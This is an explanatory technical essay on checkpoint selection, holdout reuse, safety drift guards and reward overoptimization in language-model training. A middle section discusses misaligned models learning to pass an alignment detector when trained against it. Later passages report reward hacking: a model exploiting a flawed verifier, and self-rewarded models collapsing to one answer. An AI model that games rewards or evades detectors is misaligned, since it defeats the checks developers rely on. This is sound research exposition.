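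Next they compared a classifier with two settings to a more flexible version with a separate scale for each input variable. The flexible version could imitate the simple one exactly, so its best possible performance was at least as good. Yet it did significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets and significantly worse on most. On the heart disease data, the selection criterion improved from 42.6 to 37.0 while test error rose from 16.7 to 22.8 percent.

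Choosing among 10 or 30 checkpoints of one run is a much smaller search, so this kind of damage is less likely. The risk grows when a developer also uses the same validation set to choose the learning rate, data mixture and KL penalty.

Cawley and Talbot also argue that a good selection criterion needs low noise more than it needs to be correct on average. A biased criterion can still pick the right model if its best value falls in the right place. Validation loss should be less noisy than the number of correct answers because it uses the probability of every token. For language models, though, the lowest loss often comes at the wrong step, and reducing the noise can't fix that.

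### The price of an independent test

The standard remedy is to report the selected checkpoint's score on a separate test set. Luck on the validation set is unrelated to luck on the test set, so the reported score is correct on average. Cawley and Talbot measured the bias from skipping this step. Choosing two settings on all the data before cross-validation made the error rates look better on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 points.

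An independent test set leaves fewer questions for choosing a checkpoint. A developer with 500 questions could choose the checkpoint on 250 and report its score on the other 250. The standard error of the reported score then rises from 2.2 to 3.1 points. The choice also gets worse. In the earlier example, where true accuracies varied by about a point, the real gain from picking the best of ten checkpoints falls from 1.1 points to 0.9.

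The developer can recover some of the loss by repeating the split. They choose a checkpoint on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Since the two halves may select different checkpoints, the average describes the selection rule rather than any one model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, consider this the right quantity to report. They distinguish between which candidate looked best on the data and how well the whole procedure, from search to deployment, would do on new data.

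The SIREN method first freezes a shortlist of candidates, which in the paper are mostly prompts and program configurations. It then splits a separate pool of test items many times, using one part of each split to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the weighted candidates. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, reporting the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default configuration.

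SIREN would also work on a list of saved checkpoints, but with its default setting the result is close to the average of the shortlist, while a developer normally deploys the top candidate. The weights are proportional to $\exp(s/\tau)$, where $s$ is a score between 0 and 1, and the main experiments set $\tau$ to 1. A candidate that scores 70 percent therefore gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 60 percent. Smaller values of $\tau$ would put more of the weight on the top candidate, but the statistical guarantee requires a smooth rule and doesn't automatically cover picking the single best.

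Xu and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it, which requires no extra data. They draw many random subsets of the test items, rank the models again on each, and record how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full test. The subsets must be smaller than the full test because resampling at full size is unreliable when models are nearly tied. They then scale the excess to the full test size. In a check that split 14 benchmarks in half, the method reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It should also suit checkpoints because it allows for correlated errors. However, it assumes a fixed list of candidates, and developers often add to the list after seeing the results.

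### Looking at the same questions again and again

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study what happens when each new analysis depends on earlier results from the same held-out data, as when tuning settings or checking a stopping condition. To show how misleading the held-out score can become, they generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. A classifier that combined 500 of these attributes scored over 63 percent on the held-out data.

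The standard error of that score is half a point, so the result is 26 standard errors too high. The analyst reached it by adding together thousands of small selections, each slightly favoured by luck. Choosing the best from a fixed list of useless classifiers could not produce such a high score, however long the list.

Applying a stopping rule to one run is far less dangerous than using its scores to design further runs. However often the developer checks the scores, the rule can only select one of the checkpoints that the run would produce if left to finish, so the bias can't exceed that of the highest score among them. Dwork and colleagues make a similar argument: if earlier results can be summarised in a few bits, they can't distort later analyses much. Recording which of 30 checkpoints was chosen takes less than five bits. But if the developer does ten runs, designing each in light of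 the previous ones, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of winning checkpoints. The worst-case bias then grows with the square root of the number of runs.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls access to the held-out set. When a developer requests a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the training and held-out results. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops returning results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63 percent.

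The method is too coarse for checkpoint selection, because the experiment used a threshold of 4 points, which is larger than most differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The formal guarantee by Dwork and colleagues also requires about 7.5 million held-out examples to answer 30 questions to within 4 points with 95 percent confidence, even with a budget of one. They say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they ignore them in their own experiment. A developer can get most of the benefit by keeping a final test set that nobody looks at until the last run is over.

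### The two errors of a safety guard

A drift guard that checks for harmful answers can stop a run that is fine, or let a harmful one continue. Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. If a guard makes 20 independent checks and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. If the checks are correlated, the chance is lower, but usually still well above 5 percent.

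The developer can tighten each check to the 0.25 percent level, which brings the overall false-alarm rate below 5 percent. Requiring two alarms in a row also keeps the rate below 5 percent if the checks are independent, although the guard then reacts one check later. If every check uses the same prompts, requiring a second alarm helps less, because an unlucky set of prompts can trigger both.

Missing real harm is a bigger danger with small test sets. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 1 to 5 percent and the developer tests each model on 100 prompts. The difference is 4 points with a standard error of 2.4, so by the normal approximation, a test at the 5 percent level has only about a 39 percent chance of detecting it. The approximation overstates the chance for such small counts, and with Fisher's exact test it is about 20 percent. Even by the normal approximation, an 80 percent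 chance of detection requires about 280 prompts per model. If the developer tightens each check to the 0.25 percent level to avoid false alarms, the approximate chance of detecting the same rise with 100 prompts drops from 39 to 9 percent.

"No significant change" is therefore weak evidence of safety. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of 3 percent. In their study of accuracy, Chang and colleagues correctly call a result inconclusive, rather than evidence of equivalence, when the confidence interval for a difference includes zero.

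To show that a change is small, the developer needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they choose a margin, the largest change they would accept in either direction. They conclude that the models are equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. For safety, only an increase in harm matters, so the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the upper end of the interval.

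If an original model and a new model each give one harmful answer to 100 prompts, the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in their rates is 2.3 percentage points. A test that allows an increase of at most 2 points would fail the new model, even though the observed rates are identical. If both true rates are 1 percent, the new model would need about 300 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of passing, or about 1,200 with a margin of 1 point. The margin should be chosen carefully, because an increase of 2 points from a rate of 1 percent triples the number of harmful answers.

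Selecting among checkpoints can also undermine a safety threshold. Suppose the developer keeps the latest checkpoint that refuses at least 93 percent of harmful requests, and the last five checkpoints all have a true refusal rate of 91 percent. If each is tested on 200 fresh requests, it has about a 20 percent chance of reaching 93 percent. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the five passes, in which case the developer will report a refusal rate of 93 percent or more for a checkpoint whose true rate is 91 percent.

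### Choosing by an alignment test, or training on it

The harm from a noisy test depends on whether the developer uses it to choose a finished model or to train one. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that training against the test ruins it, while using it to choose a model largely preserves it.

Suppose a share $m$ of training runs produces misaligned models. The test passes a share $a$ of aligned models and a share $f$ of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, the share of misaligned models among those that pass is

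$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{m f}{m f + (1-m)\,a}$$

If half of the runs are misaligned, and aligned models pass 90 percent of the time and misaligned ones 20 percent, then $0.10/0.55$, or 18 percent, of the passing models are misaligned. If the developer then adds the test to the training objective, and misaligned models learn to pass as often as aligned ones, $f$ equals $a$. A pass then carries no information about alignment, and 50 percent of the passing models are misaligned.

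In MacDermott's example, 90 percent of models are misaligned, and the test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, discarding models that fail and trying again raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 10 to 50 percent. He expects that training on the test would leave the chance at 10 percent, because he assumes that a tiny change to the parameters lets any misaligned model pass. He says this expectation is an intuition about how training behaves.

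He concedes several of his argument's limits. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as the rest to pass, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2 percent. Real developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which resembles training on the test, though he thinks it is much milder.

A commenter objects that training methods tend to succeed or fail together, which is a serious problem for trying again until something passes. In MacDermott's extreme example, there is a 10 percent chance that every method works and a 90 percent chance that none does. The chance of alignment is then 50 percent if the first pass comes on the first attempt, 10 percent if it comes on the second, and about 1 percent if it comes on the third. A developer who never gives up will eventually get a pass in either case, so the overall chance returns to the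 original 10 percent. MacDermott replies that testing matters only when some methods work and others don't. Real methods probably lie between the extremes, so each failure should lower confidence in the next pass.

Checkpoints from one run are an even clearer case of things that fail together. Suppose half of all runs are misaligned throughout, and the developer tests 20 checkpoints from each run and keeps any that passes. If the test's errors were independent between checkpoints, a misaligned run would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one checkpoint that passes. About half of the accepted models would then be misaligned, which is as bad as training on the test. If the errors were the same for every checkpoint, 18 percent of the accepted models would be misaligned. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on other grounds and applying the alignment test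 once.

MacDermott's conclusion that training against a detector is doomed goes further than his argument supports. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, points out that training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, some of which are more useful in training and others when held out for testing. Training on a test may also make more models aligned. In the example where half of the runs are misaligned, training on the test would beat using it only for selection if it brought that share below 18 percent, even if the test became worthless afterwards. The developer would then need another test to find out whether the training had worked. If half of the models were misaligned and two held-out tests had the same pass rates as before and made independent errors, only 5 percent of the models that passed both would be misaligned.

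## Experiments on how quality changes as a model drifts

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule depends on the angle between the proxy and gold rewards, which developers rarely know. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a setting where they can measure both rewards throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and several later experiments follow their design.

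Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. For each pair of answers, they always labelled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

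They optimised with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's parameters, but it still counts as drift because the chosen answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

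Under both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, although the proxy reward went on rising.

### Two fitted laws

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that fitted the gold reward best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model and the constants differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward climbs and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. In reinforcement learning $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore gives a later and higher peak.

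The best-of-n law is better supported than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to 6 nats, then used it to correctly predict results up to 10 nats. They picked the reinforcement learning law by trying several formulas, and it can't hold for very small drift because its slope at zero is infinite.

Random error in the proxy alone does not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold reward rises by a fixed share of every rise in the proxy (half, if the variances are equal), so optimisation never makes the answers worse. A decline requires noise with extreme errors, or a proxy that fails on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length when the answers are far too long. Gao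 and colleagues think failures on unfamiliar answers cause most of the decline.

### The best KL budget is hard to find, but a near miss is cheap

The reinforcement learning law has its peak where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The best KL budget is $(d^*)^2$, and the gold reward there is $\beta d^*$. The budget depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small error in either constant changes it greatly.

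With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak is at $d^* = 10.3$, or about 106 nats, with a gold reward of 3.09. A developer who overestimates $\beta$ as 0.33 would calculate a peak at about 58 nats, little more than half the true value. But stopping there would still give a gold reward of 2.98, only about 4 percent below the peak.

Measuring distance relative to its value at the peak, $x = d/d^*$, removes the constants. The model's reward as a share of the peak reward is then $x(1-\log x)$ in reinforcement learning and $x(2-x)$ in best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps when there was no KL penalty, so in that case $x$ is also approximately the fraction of the steps to the peak that training has completed.

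| KL relative to the best budget | KL in the example (nats) | Steps relative to the peak | Peak reward kept, reinforcement learning | Peak reward kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 27 | 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| half | 53 | 0.7 | 95% | 91% |
| equal | 106 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| double | 213 | 1.4 | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 425 | 2 | 61% | 0% |

The curve is flat near the top, which also makes the top hard to locate. A test with an error of a few percent can't distinguish 58 nats from 106. Overshooting reduces quality more than undershooting, which matters when the estimate of $\beta$ is too low. If the estimate is 0.27 instead of 0.3, the calculated budget is 223 nats and quality is about 9 percent below the peak.

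A developer who is unsure should therefore stop earlier rather than later. Only the gold reward is flat across this range, and other properties, such as the refusal of harmful requests, can keep changing.

### A KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward still depended only on how far the model had drifted. Suppose a run without a penalty passes through 40 nats on its way to 150, while a run with a penalty settles at 40. Their results imply that the two models have the same gold reward at 40 nats. The penalty makes a run converge earlier on the same curve, so they describe its effect as similar to early stopping.

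If this holds generally, a developer can see the whole curve from the saved checkpoints of one run without a penalty, whereas each penalty strength needs its own run. With a penalty, nobody has to stop the run at the right moment. But the penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably raising the gold reward, so the proxy overstated the model's quality by more.

They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. The experiment used one size of language model and one size of proxy, both with 1.2 billion parameters. PPO also restrains how far each version of the model moves from the previous one, which slows drift from the starting point even when the explicit penalty is zero. The equivalence may not hold for an algorithm without that restraint.

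### Why a budget in nats does not carry over

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the model and to overoptimise it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and some of the accumulated drift is unrelated to the reward. But a small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore say that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

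Within one method, they found that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) casts doubt on this as a general rule. It examined a training objective that rewards varied answers instead of penalising distance from the reference model. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no immediate collapse. Because the affected model was the middle one in size, a developer couldn't have used a simple trend to correct for size.

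KL seems to work better for comparing how much different methods make a model forget. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. They tested each version on skills unrelated to its new task. The KL divergence measured on the new task explained 71 percent of the variation in lost skill across both methods, and 96 percent in a toy experiment with images. The models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less because they reached the same skill on the new task with less drift.

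Shenfeld and colleagues' result does not contradict the warning about comparing optimisers, because they measured lost skills, not gold reward, and averaged KL over the base model's answers, which reverses the usual order of the two distributions. The relationship they found between KL and forgetting may also be weaker than it looks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two, so a straight line explains 27 percent of the variation, and it found cases where more drift did not bring more forgetting. However, it estimated KL from only 100 examples, which would blur any real relationship. KL is a reasonable warning sign for lost skills, but it is too loosely related to them to set one limit for every method.

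### DPO and related losses

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump with DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model to overoptimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of DPO's drift penalty. They repeated this with two related methods: IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and SLiC, which ignores a pair once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

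With a weak penalty, the win rate typically peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch (one pass through the data), then fell while KL kept growing. A developer who trained for one full epoch to avoid overfitting would have kept a model well past its peak win rate. The runs had only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat before or after the quarter mark.

The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they don't settle which formula is right. Neither formula can hold far from the peak, because both eventually give win rates below zero.

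Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest under the same penalty and its quality began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. One likely reason is that in DPO the language model also acts as the reward model, so a larger model is also a better proxy.

The win rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter model still rose and then fell when Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to its training. Length had been an obvious possible cause of the decline, because DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for longer answers in its data. The correction may even have made the decline worse, and at low KL the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. With the correction, training can still exploit features other than length.

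The DPO loss leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, and the data contain one judgment for A over B and one for B over A. Any model that keeps A and B equally likely minimises the loss. It could give each 50 percent, or give each 1 percent and put the other 98 percent on an answer that no judge saw. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues observed that training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to unseen answers.

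Metrics recorded during training were little help in finding the point where the win rate peaked. Neither the loss nor the share of correctly ranked pairs tracked the win rate. The probability of the preferred answers fell both while the win rate rose and while it declined, so a developer who stopped training when that probability began to fall would stop too early.

### Several rounds of preference training

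Developers often collect new judgments of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimise again. The fitted law gives a prediction for this. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the distances add up and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward by $\beta d\log k$. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, using four rounds for the distance of 10.3 would raise it from 3.1 to 7.4. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

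Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters. They used proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each round added judgments on 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it ended below where it started. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design tested.

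The best results came from training each new reward model on all the judgments so far and restarting the language model from its supervised fine-tuned version. Part of this benefit came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many judgments as the first. Scarce data may also have made the first-round collapse more severe. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

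When each round started from the previous round's model, the models overoptimised in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers, which leaves few distinct options for reinforcement learning to select from. Starting from a blend of earlier versions helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Stopping too late in one round therefore harms the next, unless the developer goes back to the original model.

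The formula above assumes that each round continues from the previous one, which was the worst option in the experiment. But the experiment was not a fair test of the formula, because every round ran for its full 6,000 steps instead of stopping after a short distance. It is still unknown whether several short rounds, each stopped at the right point, would produce the predicted gain.

### How the budget grows with the data

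More preference data makes the proxy more accurate, so a model should be able to drift further before it declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much further in a simplified model, where answers have normally distributed gold rewards and the developer has $M$ comparisons. The gain in gold reward can then be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

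where $K$ is the KL budget, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold reward, and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

One experiment measured the peak gold reward on newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99 percent of the variation, compared with 80 percent for $\sqrt{M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The pattern held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

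The larger datasets also covered more prompts, which may explain some of the improvement. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset came from two prompts and the largest from 1,000. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model on the proxy. A budget of 2.3 nats would therefore be unsuitable for PPO, which needs far more KL for the same improvement. The safer conclusion is that even a large increase in data justifies only a modest increase in drift.

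### What a gold reward model or a model judge can measure

Researchers can use a synthetic gold reward to score thousands of answers at every stage of training, which would be too expensive with human judges. Gao et al. and Wolf et al. also used the gold model to produce the training labels. Because these labels match the gold reward exactly, any fall in the gold reward must come from how the proxy was learned or optimised.

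The same design also hides errors in human judgment. Judges sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model trained on their judgments can learn the same mistake. When that model serves as the gold reward, its score can rise while the answers become more misleading. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Real quality may therefore peak earlier than the gold reward does, but the experiments can't show by how much. Proxy and gold models may also make the same errors, particularly if they have similar architectures and training.

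The summarisation models were trained on human preferences, but their win rates came from GPT-4's judgements. If GPT-4 judges summaries by different criteria than people do, training could produce summaries that people prefer and still lower the win rate. The early peak in DPO's win rate is therefore good evidence that quality later declined by GPT-4's standards, but somewhat weaker evidence that it declined by human standards.

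Average scores can also fail to show a gap between proxy and gold rewards. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions and found that they moved apart again at high KL, even in later rounds where the averages had become close.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, and developers use the result as the reward. This removes the need for a learned reward model, but the checker may test only part of what matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true reward can be calculated exactly. A rule allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model must explain which features decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out every correct explanation.

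In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several flawed versions of it. Under the exact reward, the true score on new rules rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed version checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra features did not lower the score. The score from this version reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough.

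The number of cited features diverged from that of the other runs within the first third of training, but the word count stayed normal. A drift guard based on citation counts could have caught the problem early, while one based on length would have missed it. A checker that graded only the final decision caused a different failure. Nearly every answer earned full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, and its true score drifted down slightly to 0.714.

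The direction of the main result is better supported than its size. In ten further runs, training with the checker that ignored extra features always produced a worse model than training on the exact reward, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. But the size of the gap varied, and a model can do worse than the exact-reward model without getting worse than it was at the start. The two original exact-reward runs ended 0.067 apart, about as much as the true score fell in training with the flawed checker.

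The rise and fall is more pronounced when the model supplies its own reward, for example by treating its most common answer as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found this pattern with every such method they tried. The timing of the decline depended mainly on whether the model's confident answers were right to begin with, and much less on engineering choices. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains the decline by comparing majority-vote labels with true ones. The votes became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, and training on the wrong votes then produced more of them. When the experimenters removed the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

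*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) says that in the worst cases, a model trained on a self-generated reward for agreement gives the same answer to every problem, which earns a perfect score. The paper also cites a finding that training on at most 128 problems was stable, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. A developer could find the stopping point by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, but not by watching the self-generated reward, which keeps rising throughout.

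A model trained with an exact checker can still overfit the training problems, so early stopping is still needed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. The reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, after which the training and held-out rewards diverged.

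The choice of score can determine whether a decline appears at all. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises growing evidence that training on verifiable rewards raises the chance that a single answer is correct but lowers the chance that at least one of many is correct, sometimes to below the base model's level. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 30 percent of attempts, and after training it might solve the first in 90 percent and the second never. Its accuracy on one attempt would rise from 30 to 45 percent, but its average chance of solving a problem within ten attempts would fall from 97 to 50 percent. A stopping rule would therefore keep the trained model if it scored single answers, but the base model if it scored ten attempts per problem.

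## Experiments with guards that limit drift during training

A developer can control how far or how fast a model drifts without knowing at what drift the gold reward will peak. Some guards adjust a penalty during training, while others cut an update short or restore earlier parameters. All of them compare an estimate of drift or damage with a target or limit, and in several experiments whether the guard helps depends on that value.

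### The adaptive KL controller

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold KL near a target updates the penalty weight $\beta$ in two steps:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

The first formula expresses the error as a share of the target and caps it at 20 percent in either direction. The second uses a tenth of that error to adjust $\beta$. The following example uses a target of 8 nats and a current $\beta$ of 0.1.

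| Measured KL (nats) | Error relative to target | Error after clipping | New $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0980 |
| 7.6 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0995 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 8.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1010 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.1020 |

Clipping prevents one noisy measurement from changing the penalty much, but it also makes the controller slow, since doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. This delay matters little in a long run. The style experiments used about 1,950 batches of answers, with one update per batch, so 35 updates are less than 2 percent of the training.

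Unlike a KL budget, the controller works in both directions. If the gold reward peaks at 5 nats and the target is 8, the controller keeps weakening the penalty until the model has drifted past the peak. Ziegler and colleagues set a target to make runs comparable and did not present 8 nats as the best value. In a test with a known reward, more KL brought a higher reward but less natural text. Since a KL penalty can act much like early stopping, choosing the target is about as hard as choosing when to stop.

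### The stop inside a PPO update

PPO implementations often have another KL threshold, which limits how far the policy moves while training on a single batch. PPO takes several training steps on each batch of samples, and with each step the samples become less typical of what the model would now produce. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of a sampled action beyond a set ratio, but, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it doesn't enforce a hard limit on KL. The implementation in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* therefore stops training on a batch once the average KL between the new policy and the policy that collected the batch passes a threshold. The default threshold is 0.01, with at most 80 steps per batch. Training then continues with a new batch, and the KL measurement starts again from zero.

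This stop limits each update but not the total drift. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Ten updates of 0.01 nats each add up to about 0.1 nats if they point in unrelated directions, and to about 1 nat if they all point the same way. For a language model, the larger total would be 1 nat per token, or 200 nats over a 200-token answer.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) points out that the stop also comes slightly late, since the program can only cancel the step after the one that pushes the measured KL over the threshold. A low KL on one batch also doesn't prove that the KL is low in general, especially since the model has just trained on that batch. For its guarantee, the paper instead bounds the KL by a constant times the distance the parameters have moved, and this bound also covers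 the last step.

The range of thresholds that work well can be narrow. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) trained simulated robots with PPO under four early-stopping settings. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the average return was 2,142 with a threshold of 0.02 and between 295 and 823 with the other settings. The same threshold was best for the two other robots, although on one of them its lead over 0.04 was within the error of three runs per setting. These results come from robot control, so 0.02 may not suit language models, but the sensitivity is a reason to test the setting rather than accept a default.

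### Where the drift estimate comes from

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that the usual estimate from sampled answers is correct on average but noisy, and can be negative even though the true KL never is. In the earlier example of twenty token choices that move from 50/50 to 90/10, the drift is 7.4 nats. An estimate from a single answer has a standard deviation of 2.9 nats, and about 1 percent of these estimates are negative. Averaging 100 answers reduces the error to 0.3 nats.

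Amini and colleagues reduce the noise without sampling more answers. At each position in a sampled answer, they compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, whereas the usual method uses only the token the model drew. This removes the noise completely in the twenty-choice example, because the divergence at each position is the same whatever came before. Some noise remains in real text, because different answers lead to different contexts. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, their method gave the most stable estimates of those they compared.

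The exact calculation needs the probability of every possible next token, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that storing these probabilities for each generated token takes a lot of memory. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a single 200-token answer requires about 10 million numbers. Keeping only the most probable tokens saves memory but slightly changes the quantity that training penalises.

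A developer can also measure drift on a fixed set of answers, but this can miss new behaviour. Suppose the reference model begins 0.1 percent of its answers with a certain phrase, the trained model begins 10 percent that way, and the two models differ by a further 30 nats in what follows the phrase. The true drift is then about 3.4 nats. If none of the stored answers contains the phrase, a token-by-token comparison on them measures only the change in the opening, about 0.4 nats. A guard with a limit of 1 nat would stop the run if it used the true drift but let it continue if it used the stored answers.

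By default, DPO training provides only the weaker measurement of drift, the one taken on stored answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) writes the DPO loss as an average over a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Each training step uses the probabilities of the stored answers under the trained model and the reference model, so the program can track drift on those answers with almost no extra computation. Measuring drift on the model's own answers requires interrupting training to generate some. This is worth doing because measurements on stored answers can't detect probability that DPO has moved to answers outside the dataset.

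### An adaptive penalty for DPO

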